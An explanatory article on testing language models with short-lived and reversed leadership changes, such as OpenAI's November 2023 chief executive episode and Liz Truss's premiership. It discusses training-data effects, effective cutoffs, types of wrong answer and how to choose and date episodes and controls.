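# Testing language models on short-lived and reversed changes of leader

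## Short-lived and reversed changes of leader as a test of what a model knows

Without a search tool, a large language model can answer a factual question only from what it learned in training. Testers often check how current a model is by asking who holds an office, because offices change hands on known dates. Most such tests use lasting changes, such as a new prime minister who goes on to govern for years. But some changes last only hours, days or a few weeks before somebody reverses them or another change overtakes them. An episode is one such short-lived change, from start to finish. A model's training text may describe the situation before, during or after an episode, or a mixture of these.

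In December 2023, someone might ask a model whose training text ends in November 2023, "Who is the chief executive of OpenAI?" The right answer is "Sam Altman", because OpenAI's board removed him in mid-November but he returned within days. The model might also answer "Mira Murati", whom OpenAI (2023) named interim chief executive when it announced the removal, or "Emmett Shear", who took over from her two days later, according to the dates in DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. It might answer "Greg Brockman", the company's president, who did not hold the top post before, during or after these events. Or it might decline to answer. The reply depends partly on where in November the training text stops and partly on how much of that text the model retained.

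### How a fact gets into a model

To train a language model, a developer runs it over enormous amounts of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next word a little better. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes this as lossy compression, in which the parameters keep some of the information and lose the rest. The procedure has no step that stores the text as documents.

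They studied this with made-up people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and city. To distinguish knowledge from memorized wording, they tested the model on sentence patterns that its training text had never used for that person. The model first learned general statistics, such as which employers appear at all. Its performance then stopped improving for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, and only afterwards did it connect particular people with particular employers. At least in this small synthetic setting, it began to make confident predictions about people who had never appeared in its training text as soon as it could make those connections.

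Those made-up people never changed jobs. Office holders do, which complicates matters.

### An office as a dated fact

"Murati is chief executive of OpenAI" was true for about two days. A statement of this sort needs a start date and an end date before anybody can mark it right or wrong. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, write an office down as a series of tenures that do not overlap:

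(h₁, start₁, end₁), (h₂, start₂, end₂), …

The correct answer for a date t is the holder hᵢ for whom startᵢ ≤ t < endᵢ. The same person can appear more than once in a series, as Altman does in OpenAI's. If a question names no date, t is the day it is asked. The correct answer to "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" was therefore Altman on 16 November 2023, Murati on 18 November, Shear on 20 November and Altman again by 23 November.

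Large test sets tend to leave such cases out. Elbadry and colleagues ask about whole years and exclude changes that happened mid-year. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected 8,746 handovers from the public database Wikidata and required a minimum tenure, so that the old fact had time to become established in training text. The minimum makes sense for studying how an old fact competes with a new one, but it would exclude a handover like the one from Murati to Shear.

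What a model can know also depends on when its training data ends. The stated cutoff is the developer's date for this, and some developers also publish a second, more cautious date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 both for the training data and for "reliable" knowledge, which Anthropic defines as the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. But for Claude Haiku 4.5, the same page gives February 2025 for reliable knowledge, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 for the end of the training data. A leader who took and lost office in spring 2025 would fall between those two dates.

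Neither date establishes the effective cutoff, the date up to which a model shows knowledge of a subject. The effective cutoff is often earlier than the stated one, but it can also be later. Semafor's *ChatGPT knows Elon Musk is Twitter’s CEO* reports that the chatbot gave 2021 as its cutoff but still named Musk, who took over in late 2022.

### Two patterns, three kinds of wrong answer

In a brief succession, or A-B-C, B replaces A and a third person soon replaces B. In autumn 2022, for example, Liz Truss replaced Boris Johnson as British prime minister, and Rishi Sunak replaced her after seven weeks. In a reversed change, or A-B-A, A leaves and soon returns, with or without a stand-in. OpenAI's episode was an A-B-A with two stand-ins, but on 20 November 2023 it looked like an A-B-C (Altman, Murati, Shear). Truss, Murati and Shear are intermediate holders, meaning that they held the office,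 in full or on an interim basis, only during the episode.

Leaders fairly often return to companies they have left, but Altman returned unusually quickly. NPR's *Sam Altman becomes the latest 'boomerang CEO'* (2023) compares him with Steve Jobs, who came back to Apple after twelve years, and Jack Dorsey, who came back to Twitter after seven. During absences that long, years of text name someone else as leader. If a model's training cutoff fell within such an absence, it would give the wrong name, which would show that it lacked information about the return. Altman's absence lasted only a few days, so hardly any model will have a cutoff within it.

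The types of wrong answer are easiest to distinguish in an A-B-C episode, such as when a model is asked who was prime minister of the United Kingdom on 1 November 2022. "Boris Johnson" is a stale answer, one that was true before the episode began but is false at the date asked about. "Liz Truss" is a partial answer, one that was true at some point during the episode but does not reflect how the episode ended. "Jeremy Hunt" is an invented answer, one that was never true, since he was chancellor at the time and has never been prime minister. Real replies are often less clear than a single name, and classifying them takes more detailed rules.

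Earlier work mostly uses fewer categories. *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts an answer as outdated if it was once correct, which covers both Johnson and Truss. Elbadry and colleagues separate stale recall, a past holder given after the cutoff, from confabulation, a name that appears nowhere in the office's timeline. One of their models named Thomas Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, where he had once been coach, and Slaven Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva, though he does not appear in their timeline for the club. They point out that existing taxonomies class both errors as fabrication. Their split is an improvement, but it would still put Truss in the same category as Johnson. That matters little for lasting changes, but for short episodes it discards the most useful part of the answer, which is which past holder the model named.

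### Why a right answer can prove so little

Here is what a model would most likely reply, depending on how much of the episode its training left in it.

| What the model holds | Chief executive of OpenAI, December 2023 | UK prime minister, 1 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the state before the episode | Altman (right) | Johnson (stale) |
| The episode up to its middle | Murati or Shear (partial) | Truss (partial) |
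| The episode and its ending | Altman (right) | Sunak (right) |

In the OpenAI column, a model with no knowledge of Altman's removal and return gives the same name as a model with complete knowledge of them. Models with no such knowledge are easy to find. Anthropic lists August 2023 as the end of Claude Opus 3's training data. The models in *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) were trained on a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 November 2023, a little over two weeks before the removal. If one of these models names Altman, its answer is correct for December 2023, even though its training data contained nothing about his removal or return.

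A tester can put this as a ratio. How far an answer should shift the tester's belief that the model holds the return depends on

P("Altman" | the model holds the return) ÷ P("Altman" | the model holds nothing of the episode).

Both probabilities are high, so the ratio is close to 1 and the answer shifts almost nothing. It does count against the possibility that the model is stuck in the middle, with Murati or Shear in charge, which is worth something. For "Sunak" in November 2022 the ratio is much larger, because a model with no trace of that autumn would normally say Johnson. (A lucky guess remains possible; Sunak had run against Truss that summer.)

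A slower reversal causes the same problem. In January 2024, Li and colleagues gave "The present president of the United States is Donald Trump" as their example of an outdated answer, from a model whose training text ended before 2021. The sentence became true again in January 2025, although the model had not changed.

Yadav (2026), in *When Old Facts Return*, proves a related result about the external memories that some AI systems use. If such a memory receives the value A, then B, then A again, the last A may report a genuine return or may come from an old document. No fixed rule based only on the values and their order can be right in both cases. Yadav tested this on 130 facts about software, with the last A always a repeat of an old statement, and accuracy fell from 98.5% to 10.8%. A guard that blocked the return of any replaced value raised accuracy to 97.7%. Without a trusted signal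 that a reversal is real, however, the same guard keeps the wrong value, so it would still record Altman as dismissed after his return to OpenAI.

The parallel is loose, because a language model does not keep its facts in a ledger of that kind. But it suggests that an A-B-A test has to look for evidence that the model contains information about the change as well as the leader's name. The obvious way is to ask who was leader on a date within the episode, when "Altman" is false and counts as a stale answer.

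The A-B-C pattern does not have this problem, and its wrong answers are also informative. Answering "Johnson" suggests that the model missed the whole episode, or that the old name outweighs what it learned about the episode. Answering "Truss" shows that the model learned of the first handover but either missed the second or learned it too weakly to recall it. A tester who marks both answers only as wrong cannot distinguish a model that missed all seven weeks of news from one that missed only the last day.

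### What hangs on the difference

These errors harm the people named in different ways. A partial answer about OpenAI includes Altman's removal, and perhaps the board's finding that he was "not consistently candid", but omits his return. OpenAI's announcement with those words is still online and has no note of his return. An invented answer can present someone who never led anything as a former leader. A stale answer lists people in posts they have left, and many such cases are documented, all involving lasting changes. In a 2025 study by public broadcasters, DW found assistants naming Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office. The Standard's *AI not a reliable source of news EU media study says* reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as pope after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him.

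The usual error counts don't separate outdated answers from fabricated ones. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* found major accuracy problems in a fifth of more than 3,000 answers, but it put "hallucinated and/or outdated" information in a single category. Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on factual questions without web access and marked each answer right, wrong or declined. The model got more questions right than its predecessor and also slightly more wrong, but those figures don't show whether the extra wrong answers were outdated or fabricated.

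When a model gives a stale answer, the right repair depends on whether it lacks the newer fact. If it does, a developer can supply the fact through search or add it with further training. Further training can damage what the model already knows. Zucchet and colleagues found that training a finished model on new individuals quickly corrupted what it had stored about the old ones. If the model already holds the newer fact, more training text is probably the wrong repair. Hossain and colleagues studied cases where four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters held both names but preferred the old one. Putting a date before the question, such as "As of 2024", made the models prefer the newer name in 61–81% of those cases.

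Fixing partial answers presumably requires training text that reports how the episode ended, whether the earlier leader returned or a third took over. More text from the middle of the episode could well make the answers worse. No experiment seems to have tested this on short episodes.

Invented answers come from guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They blame scoring that gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", because a guess can then raise the score but never lower it. They propose that scoring stop penalising "I don't know", but this would not help a model that is confident in an outdated answer, such as the name of last month's prime minister.

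The tester first chooses the episodes and dates every handover, then questions the model, sorts its wrong answers into stale, partial and invented, and finally computes scores. The tester has to date the handovers before asking the questions because the correct answer can change within two days.

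## How a change that lasted days is recorded in training text and in the model

In mid-November 2023, almost every web page that named OpenAI's chief executive named Sam Altman. A week later, there were also articles naming Mira Murati or Emmett Shear as chief executive and articles about Altman's return, and almost all the older pages were still online. A model that uses a later copy of the web as training data is trained on all of these pages mixed together, often with nothing to show which came last.

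### From the event to the text

When an episode starts, news sites publish a burst of articles within hours, many of them near-identical copies of one agency story. Each is true on the day it appears. When the episode ends, publishers rarely go back to these pages, because a news story is a record of its day. Encyclopaedia editors do overwrite the old name, usually fast, but other websites keep copies of the earlier versions. Profiles, books and anniversary pieces follow over months and years, and they are often the only documents that give both handovers. Years of older text also mention A in passing as the office holder.

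Nobody seems to have published a count of such documents for a short episode, so the numbers below are made up. They are for an A-B-C episode in which A had led a country for four years and B then led it for ten days.

| Training text ends | "A is leader" | "B is leader" | "C is leader" | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 5 of the episode | 8,000 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| One month after it | 8,100 | 1,050 | 1,000 | 60 |
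| Two years after it | 9,000 | 1,150 | 5,000 | 500 |

A's document count keeps growing after A has left office, because each new copy of the web includes old pages again. On day 5, B accounts for 7% of the documents. A month after the episode, B still has slightly more documents than C, who is the leader by then. After two years, C has far more documents than B, but A still has more than B and C together.

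If A had returned instead of C taking over, the documents that name C would name A instead. After two years, 14,000 of the 15,650 documents would call A the leader, and only the remaining tenth would contain any trace of the change.

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) provides measurements for one assumption in the table, the large amount of old text. The researchers searched the training text of RedPajama, an open family of models, for pages resembling 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, and matched each page to the most similar monthly version of the article. Over 80% of the matching pages were versions from before 2023, even though RedPajama's developers had included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

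A newer count points the same way. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, counted phrases such as "In 2008" in the training text of OLMo 2, an open model with a cutoff of December 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of training and 2010 in the second. (A page that mentions 2008 may of course date from 2023, so this measures what the text is about and not when somebody wrote it.)

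### Why the effective cutoff differs from the stated one

Cheng and colleagues give two causes for this old text. First, most developers draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A 2023 crawl collects whatever is online that year, including Wikipedia text that nobody has updated since 2016. Second, developers' duplicate filters miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. An old version of an article can therefore appear many times in the training text, while the newest version typically appears once.

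To see what this does to a model, they measured its perplexity, which is low when a text is familiar and high when the model predicts it badly, on every monthly version of their Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They took the month with the lowest perplexity as the effective cutoff. RedPajama's effective cutoff was in 2019, about four years before the date of its Wikipedia copy. The models whose effective cutoff matched the date of their Wikipedia copy, March 2020, came from developers who had deliberately included that copy three times. When the developers of Pythia, one of these models, trained another version without the duplicates, the sharp match disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

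News articles, by contrast, showed no lag. Perplexity on *New York Times* stories began to rise in early 2020, when the web crawls used to train those models ended. This suggests that a model could learn about a short episode from news coverage published right up to the end of the crawl, but learn the encyclopaedia article, where editors record the outcome, mostly from versions written before the episode. Nobody seems to have checked this.

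A model can know about events later than its best-matching month. RedPajama may well have learned of events in 2022 even though its Wikipedia text looks like 2019. van Adrichem and colleagues tested the perplexity method on 13 base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and it missed their training cutoffs by 2.71 years on average. They then gave the models openings such as "In 2021 there" and checked whether the next word was in the past tense ("was") or the present or future ("is", "will"). The first year for which the present or future beat the past tense was only 0.85 years from the cutoff on average. The models had evidently learned from their newest text, even where older versions of Wikipedia dominated.

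Someone testing a model on office holders mostly wants to know up to what date the model can answer questions about the news. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured this with 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. They chose facts nobody could have known in advance, such as the date of an actor's death. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one, and its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators. The team then put the scores in date order and ran a changepoint algorithm to find dates where the average shifts abruptly.

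The last column below shows where the OpenAI episode falls for five of their models.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Detected drops | November 2023 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | before both drops |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | between the drops |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | between the drops |
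| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | after the drop |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | after both drops |

Based on its stated cutoff, gpt-oss-120b's training data should include eight months of text about Altman's return. But its average score had already fallen from 0.72 to 0.19 two months before the board removed him. When asked, the model gave its cutoff as September 2021, which is even further from the stated cutoff.

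These are averages over all sorts of news, and the OpenAI episode had far more coverage than most of the events in the questions. A model can get questions about a month's typical stories wrong and still answer correctly about the biggest one. A detected drop before an episode is therefore a reason to expect gaps, but it doesn't prove that the episode was missing from the training data.

Drops in the middle of a model's range are harder to interpret. Between February 2023 and December 2024, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.93 on average, down from 1.25, and declined to answer 46.8% of the questions. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that an initial round of training ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic added selected newer text later. That may be right, but a dozen of the models they tested, from nine developers, have their first drop in February 2023. It seems unlikely that all nine stopped their first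 round of training then. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in the amount of web text about later events, seems at least as likely an explanation.

Developers train some models to decline questions about recent events, and a reply of "I don't know" scores badly even if the answer is in the model's parameters.

### Events just before the cutoff

A model's knowledge gets sparser towards its cutoff, even when the stated and detected cutoffs match. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, examined GPTKB, a collection of about 100 million statements from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. To build such a collection, a program asks the model for facts about one subject, then for facts about every new name in the reply, and so on. Unlike a fixed list of questions, this method also turns up facts that no tester would have thought to ask about.

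GPTKB contains 232 death dates in 2024. The monthly count dropped steeply as the year went on, with fewer than 20 dates in June and the months after it. OpenAI states that the model's cutoff is 1 June 2024. If the model's knowledge were complete up to its cutoff, the count would be fairly level until then, because people die in every month. The number of dated statements of all kinds per year peaked at 2020.

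The audit did not check each death date, and only about 75% of a sample of GPTKB's statements proved true, so some of the 232 are probably wrong. The general decline is still to be expected, because text about an event keeps accumulating long after it. Someone who dies two years before the cutoff has obituaries, an updated encyclopaedia entry and later mentions of "the late" so-and-so, while someone who dies two weeks before it may have only the obituaries.

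Thin text just before the cutoff should affect short episodes more than deaths. A model can learn of a death from a single obituary, but an episode has at least two handovers, and text about the second always has less time to accumulate. Suppose B replaces A four weeks before the cutoff and C replaces B two weeks later. The training text then includes four weeks of coverage of the first handover, two weeks of the second, and almost no retrospectives. Many models would miss the episode altogether and give the stale answer, A. Those that caught some of it would be unusually likely to give the partial answer, B. This is an inference from the death dates, and no one has measured it, but it means that a wrong answer about an episode from the last months before a stated cutoff may reflect only thin text.

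### When the model holds both names

When a model holds both names but prefers the old one, Hossain and colleagues call this parametric temporal conflict, "parametric" because both facts sit in the model's parameters. Let q be a plain question such as "Who is the head of government of Sweden?", let c be a cue that gives a date after the handover, and let "old" and "new" be the two holders' names. A model is in conflict about the office if

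P(old | q) > P(new | q), and

P(new | q, c) ≫ P(old | q, c).

In the first line, the old name is more probable when the question has no date. In the second, the new name is much more probable once the date is included. In the actual measurements, "much more" became "more". The team compared average log-probabilities per token (a word or piece of a word) so that long names were not at a disadvantage.

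A new name can win the second comparison even when the model assigns both names very low probabilities, as long as the new name's is slightly higher. The researchers therefore added a recovery filter. They kept a handover for a given model only if, with the date cue, the new name's average log-probability was at least −3, or roughly 5% per token (e⁻³ is about 0.05). They classified handovers below that threshold as unknown to the model.

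They applied this to their 8,746 handovers and four open base models.

| Model | Handovers that pass the filter | Of these, in conflict | Conflicts a date prefix resolves | Conflicts patching resolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28.2% | 4.1% | 61% | 72% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 39.8% | 7.1% | 78% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 64.6% | 8.5% | 79% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1% | 10.3% | 81% | 82% |

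The date prefix was a short phrase, such as "In 2021:", placed before the question. Telling the model to answer with the most up-to-date fact worked much less well, resolving only 15–42% of the conflicts.

Activation patching, in the last column, tests what happens inside the model. A language model processes a question in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. The researchers ran the model on the question with the date and saved the numbers for the last token at one layer. Then they ran it on the plain question, replaced the numbers at the same place with the saved ones, and let the model continue. If the new name then became the preferred one, the saved numbers must have contained whatever distinguished the two runs. They repeated this for every layer. Patching any of roughly the first 60% of the layers changed almost nothing, while patching the most effective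 layer changed the preferred name in 72–85% of the conflicts.

This supports the view that the model had the newer name available and that something late in its processing favoured the old one. It shows less about where that preference comes from. In Llama, the best layer to copy from was the last, where the numbers must already be close to a finished answer, so it is not surprising that copying them transfers the new name.

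The recovery figures of 61–81% cover only handovers where a date cue, "As of" plus a date, had already reversed the preference, because that is how the team identified the conflicts. The prefix test therefore shows that a second way of giving the date usually works where the first one did, not that dates fix stale answers in general. Across the full set of handovers, all four models preferred the old name in 53–54% of cases, and adding the date reversed that preference in only about 5–14% of those, going by the paper's rates. In the rest, the newer name was missing or too weak for a date to bring it out.

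These models also did not reliably write the new name. The main results compare the probabilities of two names that the researchers supplied. When the models wrote freely after the date prefix, they named the new holder in only 1–15% of the conflicts, partly because base models tend to ramble. For example, one reply explained that the head of state of Sri Lanka is the President.

Better evidence exists for the written answers of current assistants, though it concerns provinces instead of people. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province various places belong to. They counted a model as knowing the reform if it named the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reorganisation. At least 20 models met this standard, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Yet when the question had no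 date and did not mention the reform, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Adding only a date before the question brought six models to 100%.

The wording of the questions may explain some of this. They gave old addresses, including districts that no longer exist, and someone who asks about an old address may want the old province. When Phan and Nguyen used the new place names, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly put the new province first. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform, so that model, at least, does default to the old provinces. The question "Who is the prime minister?" doesn't hint at the past, so its wording is less likely to explain an outdated answer.

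### Does the more frequent name win?

These conflicts may arise because the old name appears in more of the training text. Hossain and colleagues proposed this explanation but tested it only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families. Neither comparison changes the number of documents that name each holder. A direct test would count those documents, or train the same model on different numbers of them.

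Some of their results fit an explanation based on document counts. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for handovers in 2020 and 2021, and Llama, which has the latest cutoff, still had many from 2022 to 2024. After a recent handover, text about the new holder has had little time to accumulate. But the models disagreed about which offices were in conflict. Of 1,287 handovers that caused a conflict in at least one model, only six did so in all four. Mistral and Llama shared 193, while the two Qwen models, which have the same training data, shared 38. If only document counts mattered, the two Qwens would probably agree more, although the smaller one also knew far fewer of the new names.

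The Pythia comparison from *Dated Data* is closer to an experiment, since the developers did change how often one version of Wikipedia appeared, and the version the model matched best changed accordingly. But frequency is not the only influence. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that after the first stage of training, OLMo 2 models gave the current year as 2015 or 2016, and their choice of verb tense pointed to 2021 or 2022, even though the most frequent year in that stage's text was 2008. So a model can learn to some extent which text is recent, even when older text is more common.

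Hossain and colleagues do not say what the frequency explanation would predict for someone who held office for a few days. Their minimum tenure applies only to the outgoing holder, so such a person could appear in their data as the newer name but not as the older one. They give no separate results for these people. What follows is inference, using the made-up counts from the first table.

- For a plain question, the most likely answer is A at all three cutoffs. Even after two years, A has 1.8 documents for each one that names C, and almost eight for each one that names B.
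- If a date after the episode rules out A, the contest is between B and C. A month after the episode they are nearly level, so partial answers should be common. After two years C leads by more than four to one, and partial answers should be rare.
- For a date within a reversed change, B should usually lose. The text that names A comes from both before and after the episode, and only the short burst supports B.
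- A model may give B's name less than 5% per token even with the right date. The recovery filter would then classify the fact as unknown, although the model might have learned it weakly.

The relevant quantity is the number of documents about a leader, not the number of days in office. Liz Truss governed Britain for seven weeks, but people have written about those weeks ever since, and there may well be more text about her than about many leaders who served for years in smaller countries. Duplicate filters also make the count uncertain. If they remove most copies of a news agency story, the burst of coverage shrinks to a few documents. If they miss the copies, B's count could be much larger than the number of independent reports.

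Some of this could be checked fairly easily with OLMo 2, because its training text is public and its cutoff of December 2023 falls a few weeks after Altman's return. Somebody could count the documents that name each of Altman, Murati and Shear as chief executive of OpenAI, then ask the model who held the post on each day of November 2023.

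## Choosing the episodes and dating them

A tester needs perhaps a few dozen episodes, because one model's answers about one boardroom crisis would be little evidence of how models handle short episodes in general. Each episode needs a correct answer for every date in the questions. The large published datasets of office holders can't supply these episodes as they stand, because their rules exclude most short-lived changes of leader.

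### What existing datasets leave out

Hossain and colleagues took their handovers from Wikidata's entries for heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. For each country, company or club, they put the holders in order of start date and treated every two neighbours as a candidate handover. They kept a candidate only if it passed a set of fixed rules, and these are the ones that affect short episodes:

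- The outgoing holder served at least 180 days.
- The outgoing holder's end date and the new holder's start date are no more than 60 days apart.
- The two holders are different people, which excludes re-elections and reappointments.
- The new holder started between 2010 and 2024.

They also say they rejected caretakers and interim holders. None of their listed rules checks for interim status, so presumably the minimum tenure and a rule against overlapping holders remove most of them.

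The table applies these rules to the Truss and OpenAI episodes and to Sébastien Lecornu, the French prime minister who resigned in October 2025 and was reappointed four days later.

| Handover | Outgoing holder's tenure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson to Truss, 6 September 2022 | 1,140 days | passes |
| Truss to Sunak, 25 October 2022 | 49 days | fails: tenure too short |
| Altman to Murati, November 2023 | over four years | passes, unless the interim rule removes it |
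| Murati to Shear, November 2023 | about two days | fails: tenure too short |
| Shear to Altman, November 2023 | about two days | fails: tenure too short |
| Lecornu to Lecornu, October 2025 | 27 days | fails: same person, too short, too late |

Recording only the change from Johnson to Truss is worse than leaving out the whole episode. Johnson would be the old answer and Truss the new one, so a model that prefers "Truss" when asked "Who is the head of government of the United Kingdom?" would count as up to date, although "Truss" is the partial answer and has been wrong since 25 October 2022. The comparison would not include Sunak. A record for OpenAI that ended with Murati would have the same defect.

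Besides mid-year changes, Elbadry and colleagues exclude any date that falls in a gap between two tenures, and their four types of fact do not include chief executives. When somebody has held a post twice, they match the name to a single tenure, the most recently ended one that began before the model's cutoff. This is sensible for a football coach who returns to a club after years away, but in an A-B-A episode it fixes in advance which of Altman's tenures the model's answer refers to, and the tester is trying to find that out.

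Datasets built from successive copies of an encyclopaedia can miss short-lived changes of leader. Phan and Nguyen describe one such dataset, EvolvingQA, whose questions come from differences between monthly versions of Wikipedia in 2023. If a leader leaves and returns between two versions, both list the same person, and the comparison shows no change.

Phan and Nguyen compare their benchmark, ViAdminShift, with ten other resources for temporal and outdated knowledge. They describe none of the eleven as built on short or reversed changes. According to their comparison, only one of the ten, EvolveBench, has dates to the day, and it covers just 132 subjects.

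A tester will probably have to assemble the episodes, but the work of Hossain and colleagues is a good starting point. Their program attaches a code to every candidate it rejects, such as SHORT_OLD_TENURE or SAME_HOLDER. They released only the accepted handovers, but they also published the queries that produced the candidates, so anyone can rerun these and keep the rejected ones. Many of those will then have to be removed. The candidates coded SAME_HOLDER, for example, include the three terms of the Canadian prime minister Stephen Harper, who held office continuously.

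### Which episodes to choose

The set needs both patterns, with a good share of A-B-C episodes, because the tester learns more from a bare name in those. Reversed changes are easier to use if they had a stand-in, because the right answer is then a different name for at least one date. Without a stand-in, the tester has to ask about the departure itself.

A question such as "Who was chief executive on 18 November 2023?" has one answer only if the same person held the post all day, in the local time of the office. Each intermediate holder should therefore have served for at least one whole calendar day. Someone who served for less can still be the subject of a question, but the question needs to give more than a date.

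Prominence is harder to handle because people think first of the episodes they remember, which are the ones journalists have kept writing about. A test made only of those would overstate how well models follow short changes. The number of news stories published during the episode or the number of visits to the leader's Wikipedia page would be a reasonable measure of coverage. A tester could then draw episodes from the whole range of coverage.

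For the same reason, some episodes should come from places where most of the coverage is not in English. Hossain and colleagues required an English name for both holders, which excludes people entered only by editors working in other languages. Phan and Nguyen note that the sources for the Vietnamese reform exist only in Vietnamese, so nobody could have made their benchmark by translating an English one. Whoever dates an episode needs to read the local documents, partly because terms for people who have resigned but are still doing the job often have no exact English equivalent.

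The last criterion is where the episode falls relative to the model's cutoff, and this differs from model to model. Elbadry and colleagues list cutoffs for six models. By these dates, the OpenAI episode came after training ended for Llama 2 and Mistral, weeks before it ended for Llama 3.1, and about seven months before for Qwen 2.5 and two versions of Gemma 2. The Truss episode is even more interesting for Llama 2, whose listed cutoff of September 2022 falls in her first month in office. (Effective cutoffs may be earlier, so these positions are only a first guess.)

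Asking the same questions of models whose training ended before an episode and models whose training ended after it is useful. If a model that finished training in September 2023 answers "Altman" for December 2023 in 95% of its replies, the tester can estimate how often a model gives that answer when it has no information about the episode. The estimate is rough because two models differ in much more than their cutoffs.

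### Control cases

Suppose a model gets 40% of the questions about short episodes wrong. That might be because the episodes were short, or because the model is bad at questions about office holders in general. To find out which, the tester needs to ask the same questions about control cases, which are either ordinary changes of leader or offices with no change.

ViAdminShift has an unusually clear set of control cases. Vietnam's reform merged 52 of its 63 provinces into 23 new ones and left the other 11 alone. Phan and Nguyen sorted the wards, the lowest administrative units, by whether their province had been part of a merger and whether the ward itself had changed. Ngọc Long, for instance, kept its name but moved from Hà Giang province to Tuyên Quang. For a ward where neither had changed, the correct province is the same before and after the reform, so outdated knowledge can't explain a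 model's wrong answer.

Other benchmarks also include unchanged facts, but these are usually unrelated to the changed ones. ViAdminShift's controls come from the same reform as its changed facts, so the same laws and much of the same news coverage apply to both. The controls are scarce because the reform left the ward itself unchanged in only 127 of 10,566 pairs of old and new wards, and Phan and Nguyen used all of those.

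A tester can also look for controls from the same event in a leadership crisis. In November 2023, stories about OpenAI regularly mentioned Satya Nadella, who was chief executive of Microsoft throughout. Adam D'Angelo sat on both the old and the new OpenAI boards. Bret Taylor replaced Greg Brockman as chair, and that change lasted.

The chair is a particularly useful control because OpenAI announced Taylor's appointment together with Altman's return. If a model names Taylor as chair in December 2023 but Murati as chief executive, its training text must extend past the end of the episode, so something other than the cutoff caused the error. If it names both Taylor and Altman, the tester knows that "Altman" isn't simply left over from before his removal, but not whether the model has learned about the removal itself.

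This control is imperfect because far fewer people write about board chairs than about chief executives. Each episode therefore also needs an ordinary change in the same type of office, with similar coverage and at a similar distance from the cutoff. For Lecornu's resignation, this can be his succession of François Bayrou in the same office a month earlier. Emmanuel Macron remained president throughout, so the presidency can serve as the office with no change.

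Controls have to be as hard as the questions they accompany. Phan and Nguyen removed 779 items from their comparison because the question contained the new ward's name, so a model could copy it. A question about who led "the second Lecornu government" would have the same flaw. Wikidata has entries for individual governments as well as for countries, so questions generated from it automatically could well include some that contain their own answers.

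### A timeline for OpenAI

A timeline is the tester's dated record of who held the office and in what capacity. The OpenAI timeline begins on Friday 17 November 2023, when the company announced that Altman would depart and that Murati would be interim chief executive, "effective immediately". *Fortune* had published Robison's (2023) *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* on its website by 3:40 p.m. Eastern time (12:40 p.m. in San Francisco).

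An organisation's announcement is the best source for a formal act but not for what happens next. In the same post, OpenAI said that Brockman would remain in his role, but he resigned within hours.

Two days later Murati was replaced too. Robison (2023), in *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO*, reported just before midnight Eastern time on Sunday 19 November that the board member Ilya Sutskever had told staff of Shear's appointment. The photo caption still described Murati as interim chief executive, while the text called her the previous one. A tester or program that took the date from the article and the name from the caption would get the timeline wrong.

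*The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* also dates the start of Shear's term to the 19th, but Axios' *Who is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's new interim CEO after Altman's ouster* (2023) dates it to Monday the 20th.

Sources date Altman's return to 21, 22 or 29 November. *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes a statement from late on Tuesday the 21st that the company had "an agreement in principle" for him to return. Its headline, from the next morning, already treats the return as complete. DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) dates the statement to Wednesday the 22nd, probably because late Tuesday in San Francisco was already Wednesday in Germany, where DW is based.

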